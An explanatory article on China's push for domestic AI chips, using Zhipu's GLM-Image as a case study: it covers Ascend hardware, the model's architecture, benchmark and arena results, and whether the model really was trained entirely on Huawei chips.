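# GLM-Image and China's effort to make and use its own AI chips

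## AI chips, model training and what self-sufficiency means

GLM-Image is an image generator that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released on 14 January 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Zhipu said it trained the model entirely on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. This is unusual, because leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on chips from the US company Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022. The release is therefore relevant to how much AI work China can do with chips it designs and makes itself, which depends a good deal on what counts as AI work and what counts as making a chip.

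### What an AI accelerator does

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in large tables called matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by some of these matrices and passes the result on. An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend chip, is a chip built for this arithmetic. It has many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a few powerful cores.

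An AI chip has two main components, according to a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by the research organisation Epoch AI. A logic die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, does the computing. Next to it, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, holds the data and feeds it to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so newer accelerators have several in one package. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip in 2025, has two. "Chip" can therefore mean one die or the whole package, and production figures that mix the two meanings can be wrong by a factor of two.

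Fast arithmetic units are of little use if data reaches them too slowly. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from a laboratory at the state-owned operator China Telecom, describes the 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic but relatively short of memory bandwidth and of "vector" computing power, which handles much of the work that is not matrix multiplication. The laboratory therefore gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, because wider layers mean larger matrix multiplications with fewer interruptions between them. This made training about 10% faster.

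Training joins thousands of accelerators for two reasons, and the first is memory. China Telecom's model has 285 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 570 gigabytes, while a 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more than that, because the system also stores a gradient for every parameter (which way to adjust it, and how strongly) and a running record of past adjustments. Only 17 billion of the parameters are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token goes to only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". This reduces the arithmetic, but the full set of parameters still has to be in memory.

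Using many chips also shortens training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took 2.664 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. One chip would have needed about 304 years, but DeepSeek used 2,048 and finished in under two months.

When training is split this way, each accelerator handles its own share of the data or the model, and at every step the accelerators have to exchange results before they can go on. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports measurements from training a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 Ascend 910C cards. A step took about 7.5 seconds. The cards spent 65.1% of that time computing and 31.4% on communication that the system could not overlap with computation, and they sat idle for the rest. Most of the delay came from sending tokens to experts on other cards. A weak network between chips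 can therefore waste the capacity of good chips. Huawei is comparatively strong in networking. It links 384 Ascend chips into a single high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, and Epoch AI thinks large systems are arguably where Huawei competes best.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) describes three phases that a model passes through. In pre-training, the most computationally demanding phase, the model learns general patterns from massive data sets. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions. Developers use worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a grader scores them. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

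Pre-training can take far more computing than post-training. For DeepSeek-V3, pre-training took about 96% of the chip hours, an extension to longer texts took 4%, and post-training took 5,000 hours, or roughly 0.2%. But that was in 2024, and post-training has since grown enough that it is no longer negligible. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 100,000 chip hours for reinforcement learning, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open American model, counts about nine days of post-training, in part because the developers had to run each stage several times to find good settings. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning alone for the larger of two models, while DeepSeek's estimate for all of V3's training, at rental prices, was $5.6 million.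 This comparison is rough because the two sums may not have been calculated the same way.

Post-training also involves a different mix of work from pre-training. In the MiMo run, 43.8% of the cost went on generating answers, which is a form of inference. A laboratory could in principle run this part on chips that it would not trust with the rest. Some kinds of post-training also remain small. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning every parameter of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an existing model, on 128 Ascend 910C chips, in an 800-step run with no skipped steps. China Telecom used 8,192 of the same chips, 64 times as many, to pre-train its 285-billion-parameter model.

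Pre-training is the hardest phase for a new chip, partly because of the volume of work and partly because the accelerators must run in step. One failed machine can stop the whole job, and the more machines there are, the sooner one fails. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, documents this on what it calls early-life hardware, meaning accelerators too new for their faults to be well understood. The problem applies to new hardware in general, not to Chinese chips in particular. For jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators, the median time between failures was 2.67 hours. Many faults had no clear error code, and some jobs hung.

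Wrong arithmetic is worse than a crash in one respect, because it may go unnoticed. The Microsoft team found a multiplication routine that gave different results for identical blocks of numbers, and an error in how the vendor's software computed gradients. Such small errors can build up over weeks before the model visibly stops learning, and engineers then have to work out whether the fault lies in the chip, its software or their own training recipe. One investigation took 14 days, after 15 days of wasted training, and traced the fault to the recipe. New hardware can still train a large model, given enough engineering. After resolving its problems, the team trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 2,048 accelerators over 75 days with a single stability incident.

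Inference demands less of chips than training does. Users' requests are largely independent, so an operator can run many copies of a model on small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer takes a lot of memory bandwidth, so a chip that is good at only one of these can still be useful. Huawei designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, for the reading stage, with slower and more plentiful memory.

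Inference can still be difficult, though. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to serve two large models on a system of 16 Ascend 910 cards. Both eventually ran correctly, but only after the engineers patched the source code twelve times, switched off several features meant to improve speed, and built external tools to cope with recurring hardware faults. They concluded that the hardware was capable and that the main burden was the engineering effort.

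### From design to software

China's two leading designers of AI accelerators are Huawei and Cambricon, a specialist AI chip company. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that they are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Designing chips and manufacturing them are separate businesses. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips, and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading contract chip manufacturer, makes them.

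Huawei's main manufacturer inside China is SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC makes AI chips on a 7-nanometre-class process, a label that refers to a generation of manufacturing more than to a measurement of anything on the chip. This class includes its N+2 process and the newer N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's coming chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI. The difference is largely due to China's inability to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Factories need these machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview of the Chinese industry by the German institute MERICS. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive and makes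 errors more likely. Errors lower the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, especially when the dies are large.

Memory comes from another set of companies. The established HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and US export controls have cut Chinese designers off from their latest products. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to expand HBM output. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as late as November 2026. Huawei nonetheless ships HBM that it calls its own, but it does not name the manufacturer.

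A finished chip still needs software, and Nvidia leads there too. Its CUDA programs and tools turn a model's operations into instructions for its GPUs. Huawei's CANN does the same for its Ascend chips. Researchers usually write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs on top of this software. Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore, and its software can also translate models written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, as Tom's Hardware notes. Translation helps only to the extent that CANN has a correct and fast version of each operation the model uses. CUDA mostly has these, because leading laboratories have spent years pushing Nvidia's hardware to its limits and exposing problems for Nvidia to fix. Epoch AI puts CANN years behind but thinks it could catch up, because a shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese laboratories a reason to push Huawei's hardware in the same way.

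US export controls affect several of these links. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, or to send chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The threshold for logic chips was 16 or 14 nanometres and below, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, has revised the rules repeatedly, most recently in November 2026. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people. Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed party with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, to the extent specified in that party's entry, and applications usually face a presumption of denial. Listing does not ban all dealings, according to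 the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and in 2020 the US government extended the restriction to foreign manufacturers that use US technology to supply it, including TSMC.

### Five meanings of self-sufficiency

With chips, phases and suppliers laid out, "self-sufficiency in AI chips" comes apart into at least five different achievements:

1. running models on domestic chips;
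2. post-training models on domestic chips;
3. pre-training models on domestic chips from scratch;
4. making those chips at home in sufficient number;
5. making them with domestic tools and domestic memory.

China is furthest along with running models. Shen reports that domestic chips were widely used for inference by June 2026. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had SenseNova Loop-9B working on their hardware on 17 November, the day the Chinese company SenseTime released it. Same-day support shows that a model runs but gives little indication of how fast or how cheaply. The twelve patches in the 16-card trial are a reason to check both.

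A laboratory can take a model that someone else pre-trained on Nvidia hardware, post-train it on Ascend chips and truthfully announce training on Chinese chips. The third item therefore includes the words "from scratch", which make it a much harder test. Shen wrote in June that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. In November, China Telecom published a report showing that it had pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model on thousands of Ascend chips, though that model may or may not count among the top ones.

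The two remaining achievements concern factories, where self-sufficiency can be judged against domestic demand or against Nvidia's output. Huawei falls short of domestic demand because production limits keep it from filling its orders. It is much further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. China is further still from self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools and memory. Only about 240,000 of the roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate carry Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC began testing a Chinese-built deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine in 2025, but MERICS cautions that volume production can come years after a test.

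A country can run its models on chips it designed without being able to make those chips, as Huawei's 910C shows. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights took several samples apart that year and found logic dies from TSMC and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by getting around export controls, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder. Each 910C uses two dies, so the stock is enough for about 1.45 million chips. A Chinese company could serve all its users from these chips, call them domestic because Huawei designed them, and still depend on a stock that nobody in China could replenish. A pre-training run on Huawei chips could depend on the same stock. The 8,192 cards in China Telecom's run contain 16,384 logic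 dies, less than 1% of the total.

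## GLM-Image: how the model works and how well it performs

GLM-Image is small compared with the language models described so far. Its two main parts have 16 billion parameters in total, while China Telecom's model has 285 billion. One part produces a coarse description of the picture, and the other turns that description into an image. The parts have different origins and Zhipu post-trained them separately, so any claim about how the model was made involves several components.

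### From a prompt to a picture

Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-Image*, includes an example prompt for a magazine-style recipe for raspberry mousse cake, with a title and a photo at the top, an ingredients list at the bottom left, four illustrated steps at the bottom right and a strip of cooking times along the lower edge. The prompt gives 59 words that must appear in the picture, such as "Gelatin sheets 10g" and "Whip egg whites to stiff peaks". The picture should be 1,152 pixels wide and 1,024 high. Zhipu recommends that users first have its language model GLM-4.7 improve the prompt.

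The prompt then goes to the autoregressive generator, which has 9 billion parameters. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, as language models do when they write text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence. Zhipu started from its existing language model, GLM-4-9B-0414, and expanded its vocabulary with tokens that stand for pieces of a picture.

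These visual tokens need a tokenizer, a separate network that converts each patch of an image into an entry from a fixed list. During training, the tokenizer turns real pictures into sequences of tokens, and the generator learns to predict the next token, as it would with text. Zhipu took the tokenizer's weights from an earlier project, X-Omni, according to Zhipu AI's Chinese model card, *GLM-Image*. The Decoder describes the generator's output as a semantic representation, meaning it captures the picture's content and layout and leaves the fine detail for later.

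For the recipe poster, the generator first produces about 256 tokens that represent the whole picture in compact form. It then produces a longer sequence of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, depending on the size of the image. These figures are consistent with one token per 32-by-32-pixel square, which would give the poster 36 columns and 32 rows, or 1,152 tokens. Each token in the longer sequence depends on the first 256, so the position of the ingredients list is already settled when the generator starts on the detailed version of the title.

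The model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different posters. By default, it picks only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 75% of the probability. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most likely of these. Zhipu warns that a higher temperature makes the pictures more varied but less stable.

The visual tokens next go to the diffusion decoder, which has 7 billion parameters. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it builds on CogView4, an earlier image model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, the software mixes a real image with random noise, and the network learns to predict how to get back to the image. GLM-Image uses a variant called flow matching, which in its usual form makes the mixture a simple blend. At noise level *t*, between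 0 and 1, the network's input is:

(1 − *t*) × image + *t* × noise

The network learns to predict the direction that leads from the image to the noise, called the velocity. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, 50 times in Zhipu's example. A single large step would work badly, because many images are compatible with pure noise and the network's best prediction is a blurred average of them. After each small step, fewer images remain compatible, so the next prediction is sharper. All of this happens on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which another network expands into pixels at the end.

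*Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026), a paper on training a faster version of the decoder, lists what the decoder receives at every step: the noisy latent, the noise level, the visual tokens stretched to fit the latent's grid, and an encoding of the words to be rendered. The decoder does not receive the rest of the prompt, so if the visual tokens fail to capture the mint leaves on the cake, it has no other information about them.

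A glyph encoder, a small text model called Glyph-ByT5, encodes the words by representing the shape of each character. The visual tokens are poorly suited to this because a patch 32 pixels wide can contain several small letters, and one token from a fixed list can hardly specify every stroke. Language models also tend to handle common words as single tokens, so they learn spelling only indirectly. With the glyph encoder, the visual tokens only have to set where "Gelatin sheets 10g" goes, and the encoder supplies the letters. This works only if the software can tell which words belong in the picture, so Zhipu tells users in the model card to put them in quotation marks.

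The model can also edit an existing photo, change its style or place the same person in a new scene. The repository's example moves the subject of a photo from a snowy forest to an underground station.

### Post-training the two parts

After the main training, Zhipu improved both parts by reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, automatic graders score a group of outputs, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

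advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four versions of the recipe poster score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the first version has an advantage of about 1.6, the second has zero, and the other two have about −0.8 each. Training adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the first more likely and outputs like the last two less likely. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, the developers do not need another network to estimate how good a typical output would be.

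The autoregressive generator and the decoder had different graders. *Refining Words in Pictures* lists three for the generator: a vision-language model that scored how well the image matched the prompt, a text-recognition model that scored how legible the writing was, and HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences, which scored visual appeal. The decoder's graders focused on detail. LPIPS measured how far the output differed from a reference image in ways people would notice, another grader checked that hands were anatomically correct, and a text-recognition model again scored the writing.

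Grading the generator and decoder separately makes it easier to correct whichever one caused a fault. If a poster has a missing ingredients list and a malformed letter, for example, the first fault probably comes from the generator and the second from the decoder, but a single score for the whole poster would not distinguish them. Legible text was the only goal the two parts shared, and GLM-Image later scored best on it.

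### Benchmark scores

The scores mainly show whether the training worked. They are a poor measure of the chips, because the same data and training method should produce about the same model on any hardware that does the arithmetic correctly.

Zhipu published results on five benchmarks. The table shows them for GLM-Image and some of the models it is compared with in the GLM-Image repository. Alibaba makes Qwen-Image and Z-Image, ByteDance makes Seedream, and Google makes Nano Banana. Higher scores are better on all five benchmarks.

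| Model | Open weights | CVTG-2K, word accuracy | LongText-Bench, English / Chinese | DPG-Bench | OneIG-Bench, English / Chinese | TIIF-Bench, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | yes | 0.9116 | 0.952 / 0.979 | 84.78 | 0.528 / 0.511 | 81.01 / 81.02 |
| Qwen-Image | yes | 0.8288 | 0.943 / 0.946 | 88.32 | 0.539 / 0.548 | 86.14 / 86.83 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | yes | 0.8604 | 0.956 / 0.965 | 87.20 | 0.530 / 0.515 | 83.24 / 84.93 |
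| Z-Image | yes | 0.8671 | 0.935 / 0.936 | 88.14 | 0.546 / 0.535 | 80.20 / 83.01 |
| Seedream 4.5 | no | 0.8990 | 0.989 / 0.987 | 88.63 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 90.49 / 88.52 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | no | 0.7788 | 0.981 / 0.949 | 87.16 | 0.578 / 0.567 | 91.00 / 88.26 |

CVTG-2K tests whether a model can write several pieces of English text in one image. It has 2,000 prompts, according to LLM Stats' *CVTG-2K*. GLM-Image's word accuracy, the share of words it rendered correctly, was 0.9116, the highest of the nine models Zhipu compared, including the closed ones. On a 59-word poster as hard as the average test item, GLM-Image would get about five words wrong, which would need correcting before printing. Seedream 4.5 would get about six wrong and Qwen-Image about ten. GLM-Image's lead is small over the best closed model but substantial over open models.

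The benchmark also reports a score based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the image into the intended text. This score penalizes near misses less than counting wrong words does. If "Gelatin sheets" comes out as "Gelatin sheats", half of the words are wrong but only one of 14 characters is. GLM-Image scored highest on this measure too, with 0.9557. A third measure, CLIPScore, compares the whole image with the prompt, and GLM-Image came seventh of the nine on it.

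LongText-Bench covers longer passages and multi-line text in settings such as signboards, slides and dialogue boxes. Zhipu's developer documentation, *GLM-Image*, says that the model ranked first among open models in both Chinese and English. This is true for Chinese, where only the closed model Seedream 4.5 scored higher, but wrong for English, where Qwen-Image-2512 is slightly ahead in Zhipu's own table, at 0.956 to 0.952.

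The other three benchmarks are broader, and GLM-Image does worse on them. DPG-Bench uses long prompts that describe several objects, their attributes and how they relate to each other, and a language model judges whether the image matches. GLM-Image scored 84.78, below both versions of Qwen-Image and both versions of Z-Image, and just above the 84.19 scored by Janus-Pro, a much older open model from DeepSeek.

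OneIG-Bench combines several abilities in one score, including matching the prompt, rendering text, reasoning, style and output variety. GLM-Image scored below all three open rivals in the table in both languages, although it trailed Qwen-Image-2512 by only 0.002 in English and 0.004 in Chinese. TIIF-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions, with a short and a long wording of each prompt. GLM-Image scored higher than Z-Image on the short prompts and lower on the long ones, and it was between five and six points behind Qwen-Image on both.

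Zhipu claims in its documentation that GLM-Image renders text better than any other open model, and its results support this on CVTG-2K and on long Chinese passages. It also says in the repository that the model's general image quality is in line with mainstream diffusion models. This is fair compared with older open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [dev], but the Alibaba models available at the time were mostly better. Although Zhipu had trained the generator for visual appeal, it published no test of this, as *Refining Words in Pictures* points out.

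### Price and standing in late 2026

At launch, Zhipu charged $0.015 per image through its online service, or $15 per 1,000 images. That was cheap compared with the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists prices per 1,000 images of $40 for Seedream 4.5 and $134 for Google's Nano Banana Pro, both released before GLM-Image, but only $5 for Alibaba's open Z-Image Turbo. It lists GLM-Image at $50, which conflicts with the price in Zhipu's documentation.

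Users who run the open weights themselves pay Zhipu nothing, and the MIT licence allows commercial use. At two bytes per parameter, the two main parts take up 32 gigabytes. Zhipu measured peak memory use of about 38 gigabytes when generating one image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which took about a minute on an Nvidia H100. According to the model card, the model can run in about 23 gigabytes, but more slowly, if the software moves parts out of the accelerator's memory when they are not in use.

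Blind votes by users give a better idea of visual appeal than Zhipu's benchmarks do. Artificial Analysis shows people two images made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and converts their choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If one model's rating is *d* points below another's, the formula predicts that it will win this share of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

GLM-Image had a rating of 889 in a version of the ranking whose newest entries date from September 2026. It ranked 104th of 165 models, and 23rd among those with open weights. The highest-rated open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1,035. By the rating formula, GLM-Image would get about 30% of the votes in a direct comparison with Qwen-Image-2.1, and about 15% against the overall leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst.

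Newer competition only partly explains GLM-Image's ranking, because the model was already behind the best open models in general appeal when Zhipu released it. Several open models from the last months of 2025, including Z-Image Turbo, FLUX.2 [dev] and HunyuanImage 3.0, rank above it. Its rating is almost the same as the 888 of the original Qwen-Image, from August 2025. Its price is also no longer unusual. Meta's Muse Image, a closed model from July 2026, costs $10 per 1,000 images and ranks seventh.

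GLM-Image ranked similarly on Arena (2026), another site that ranks models by users' votes. It was 64th of 70 overall on 5 June. By late November it was 81st of 88 for art, and 75th of 87 in another of the site's rankings, dated 21 November. Qwen-Image-2.1 was the best open model in both November rankings.

The votes on text are harder to reconcile with Zhipu's scores. In April 2026, three months after its release, GLM-Image ranked only 42nd of 54 in Arena's text-rendering category, slightly better than its 48th place for photorealistic images. Four open models from Alibaba ranked above it for text, probably the same four that it had beaten on CVTG-2K. GLM-Image had only 1,401 votes, so its order relative to the two closest of these models is uncertain.

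One likely reason is that voters compare whole pictures, so a correctly spelled poster can lose to a better-looking one with a misspelling. Another possible reason is that many users leave out the quotation marks, which would leave the glyph encoder with no text to encode. CVTG-2K measures spelling much more directly, and spelling is close to what the text-recognition graders rewarded in training.

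## What "trained entirely on Ascend" covers

Zhipu and Huawei announced GLM-Image together on 14 January 2026. The most detailed account of its training is a notice published that day by the developers of Huawei's MindSpore framework, *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026). The title translates roughly as "Zhipu, with Ascend and MindSpore, open-sources the first state-of-the-art multimodal model trained on a home-grown computing base". A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, in this case text and pictures.

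In the opening paragraph of its notice, MindSpore calls GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art model trained "throughout" (全程) on such a base. It later makes the narrower, more specific claim that the model's autoregressive generator, which plans the picture, went through the whole process, from data preparation to large-scale training, on Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore. It doesn't make this claim about the diffusion decoder, which draws the picture.

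Press reports mostly repeated the broad version of the claim. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) described the model as fully trained on domestic chips, and Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026) described it similarly. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) went further and called it "China's first fully domestically-trained AI model".

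eWeek's version is wrong if "fully domestically-trained" means what it meant for GLM-Image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, had presented a multimodal model trained "end-to-end" on Ascend chips four months earlier. They work at Huawei, and their model reads pictures but does not generate them. MindSpore's own "first" is easier to defend because it applies only to state-of-the-art models, though GLM-Image was state of the art only in rendering text, and only among open models.

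Outsiders cannot check the claim by examining the released weights. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same data with their Ascend software and with Llama-Factory, a training tool from the Nvidia ecosystem, and the benchmark results differed by no more than 1.5 points. A good score therefore doesn't show which chips a developer used. The claim depends on statements by Zhipu and Huawei, both of which benefit from it.

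### What is known about each part

GLM-Image combines several networks, most of which come from earlier models. The table lists each network's origin and what Zhipu or MindSpore has stated about the hardware used to train it.

| Part | Starting point | Stated training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive generator | GLM-4-9B-0414, a Zhipu language model | Ascend, for the training that turned it into an image generator |
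| Visual tokenizer | Weights from the X-Omni project | None |
| Diffusion decoder | CogView4, an earlier image model | None, apart from the general word "throughout" |
| Glyph encoder | Glyph-ByT5, an existing text model | None |

The tokenizer and glyph encoder matter little here because they are supporting networks that Zhipu reused from earlier work. The decoder matters more because it produces the image and has 44% of the parameters in the two main parts.

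There is some evidence that Zhipu trained the decoder on Ascend too. Among the features that supported GLM-Image, MindSpore lists an operator called AdamW EMA, which reduces swings in the loss late in the training of diffusion models. (The loss is the measure of error that training tries to lower.) AdamW is a common rule for updating parameters. EMA stands for exponential moving average, a second copy of the parameters that changes more slowly. With a typical setting, each step updates the copy like this:

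new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current parameters

The averaged copy of the parameters reflects roughly the last thousand steps, so a few unlucky steps hardly affect it. This helps in diffusion training because the software draws a random noise level for each picture, and some draws are much harder than others. The combined operator updates the parameters and the average together, so it reads the parameters from memory once instead of twice.

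MindSpore's mention of this operator makes it plausible that the decoder was trained on Ascend, but the published statements do not establish it. The generator is not a diffusion model, so mentioning the operator would be odd if nobody had used it on the decoder. But MindSpore introduces it as one of several operators that Huawei's CANN library provides, and does not say that Zhipu used it on the decoder. Huawei's engineers may simply have been listing what their library offers for models of this type.

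A smaller uncertainty is whether all of the reinforcement learning ran on Ascend chips. MindSpore lists this phase among those it sped up, along with pre-training and fine-tuning on worked examples. The automatic graders scored finished pictures, so something, presumably the decoder, first had to turn the generator's tokens into pictures. The graders are neural networks too. Zhipu could have run all of this on Ascend, or run some of it elsewhere and still updated the generator's parameters only on Ascend.

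### The model Zhipu started from

The generator started from GLM-4-9B-0414 instead of random parameters, so it already had the language ability that model acquired in pre-training. This helps a good deal, because an image generator has to interpret a prompt before it can plan a picture.

Zhipu names the earlier model in the GLM-Image repository but doesn't say what hardware it was trained on. It was probably trained on Nvidia chips, since leading Chinese laboratories have mostly used them, but this is an inference from general practice. If it is right, part of the computation behind GLM-Image ran on Nvidia hardware, and "trained entirely on Ascend" is true only of the work Zhipu did after the language model was finished.

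Huawei researchers have used a similar phrase, "end-to-end on Ascend", to cover only the training stages they ran themselves. Chen and colleagues built the smaller version of MindVL on Alibaba's Qwen3 language model and the larger one on DeepSeek-V3, and trained only a small connecting network from scratch. DeepSeek had pre-trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips, so the most expensive part of the larger MindVL's training took place on Nvidia hardware.

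Still, Zhipu did more than fine-tune a finished product. It had to teach a language model to produce sequences of thousands of visual tokens, which usually takes a very large number of pictures and much the same machinery as pre-training. Developers often call such work continued pre-training, and it falls between post-training and pre-training from scratch. It fits the trend Shen described in June 2026 of a growing number of Chinese laboratories experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto domestic chips.

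### Which Ascend chip the servers hold

Some reports name the Ascend 910C as the chip behind GLM-Image, but the server's model number, Atlas 800T A2, suggests the older 910B. Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* lists this server in the A2 training series, while the similarly named Atlas 800T A3 belongs to the separate A3 series. The *FAQs* for vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, also separate the two series, with a package of CANN routines labelled "910b" for the A2 and a different package for the A3. *MixServe* (2026), a paper on serving large language models, describes experiments on four Atlas 800T A2 servers, each with eight Ascend 910B chips that have 64 gigabytes of memory apiece.

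Huawei's chip names are easy to confuse. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) calls the later chip with two dies "Ascend 910". The first generation of the 910, from 2019, included a model called the 910 B, according to an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 910B series, without the space, is a different generation that appeared in Huawei's documentation in 2022.

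The difference between the 910B and the 910C affects any estimate of the training run. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Ascend chips for scientific computing, gives the 910B a peak of 294.9 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. The 910C has two dies that each reach 378.9 trillion, for a total of about 758 trillion, or 2.6 times the 910B's peak. Assuming that Zhipu used 910Cs would probably greatly overstate its computing power per chip.

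The 910B was an old chip by January 2026 standards. CSET compares it with Nvidia's A100 from 2020, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second. Chen and colleagues list 989 trillion for Nvidia's later H800.

It is also unclear how much of these chips was made in China. CSET reports that SMIC is commonly believed to make the 910B on its N+2 process, but MindSpore did not say which factory made Zhipu's chips, and Huawei also had a stock of TSMC dies. The memory almost certainly came from abroad, as in most Ascend chips. MindSpore's phrase "home-grown computing base" is therefore safest to read as describing who designed the chips and wrote the software.

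### Nvidia timings for a model trained on Ascend

The inference figures in the GLM-Image repository come from an Nvidia chip. On one H100, the model took 252.59 seconds to generate a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and 64.34 seconds to generate one of 1,024 by 1,024. Generating four of the smaller pictures together took 108.22 seconds, or about 27 seconds each. Zhipu warned that the software was not yet well optimised, and the gain from batching suggests that generating a single picture leaves much of the chip idle.

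These timings do not contradict the training claim. Any suitable accelerator can use the weights, and most people who download an open model outside China have Nvidia hardware. Zhipu's example code also assumes an Nvidia GPU.

The model also runs on Ascend. MindSpore's notice links to a software package for the Atlas 800I A2, the inference counterpart of the training server, and a guide on the code-hosting site GitCode explains how to run GLM-Image on a single card of that machine. The card should have enough memory, since the largest pictures needed about 45 gigabytes on the H100 and most versions of the 910B have 64. The GitCode setup uses PyTorch, a competitor to MindSpore that originated in the US, so people can use GLM-Image on Huawei's chips without adopting all of Huawei's software. Zhipu's repository lists timings for the H100 but none for Ascend.

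### How the engineers made training faster

MindSpore describes three kinds of optimisation for GLM-Image, each addressing a way an accelerator can lose time waiting.

The largest gain, 20% faster training, came from changing how the server hands work to its accelerators. A training program runs on an ordinary processor, called the host. For every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the host executes Python code, works out the dimensions of the result and submits the operation to the accelerator. In "dynamic graph" mode, which MindSpore used here, the host does this one operation at a time while the program runs. Researchers like this mode because they can easily inspect and change the model, but the accelerator runs out of work if the host is too slow.

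According to MindSpore, the host was too slow because a single thread did all of this preparation. Ascend servers have processors with many cores, so most of the host's capacity went unused. The engineers split the preparation into a pipeline, so that one thread runs the Python code for a new operation while others work out dimensions for earlier operations and submit them.

An invented example shows how this can produce a 20% gain. Suppose each operation needs 96 microseconds of preparation, in three stages of 32 microseconds, and then 80 microseconds on the accelerator. With a single thread, the accelerator gets new work every 96 microseconds and is idle for 16 of them. With the pipeline, a new operation is ready every 32 microseconds, so the accelerator is never idle. The time per operation falls from 96 to 80 microseconds, which makes training 20% faster.

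Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with MindVL and used a similar pipeline for submitting operations. They also tied tasks to particular processor cores so that the cores would not lose time fetching data from distant parts of the server's memory.

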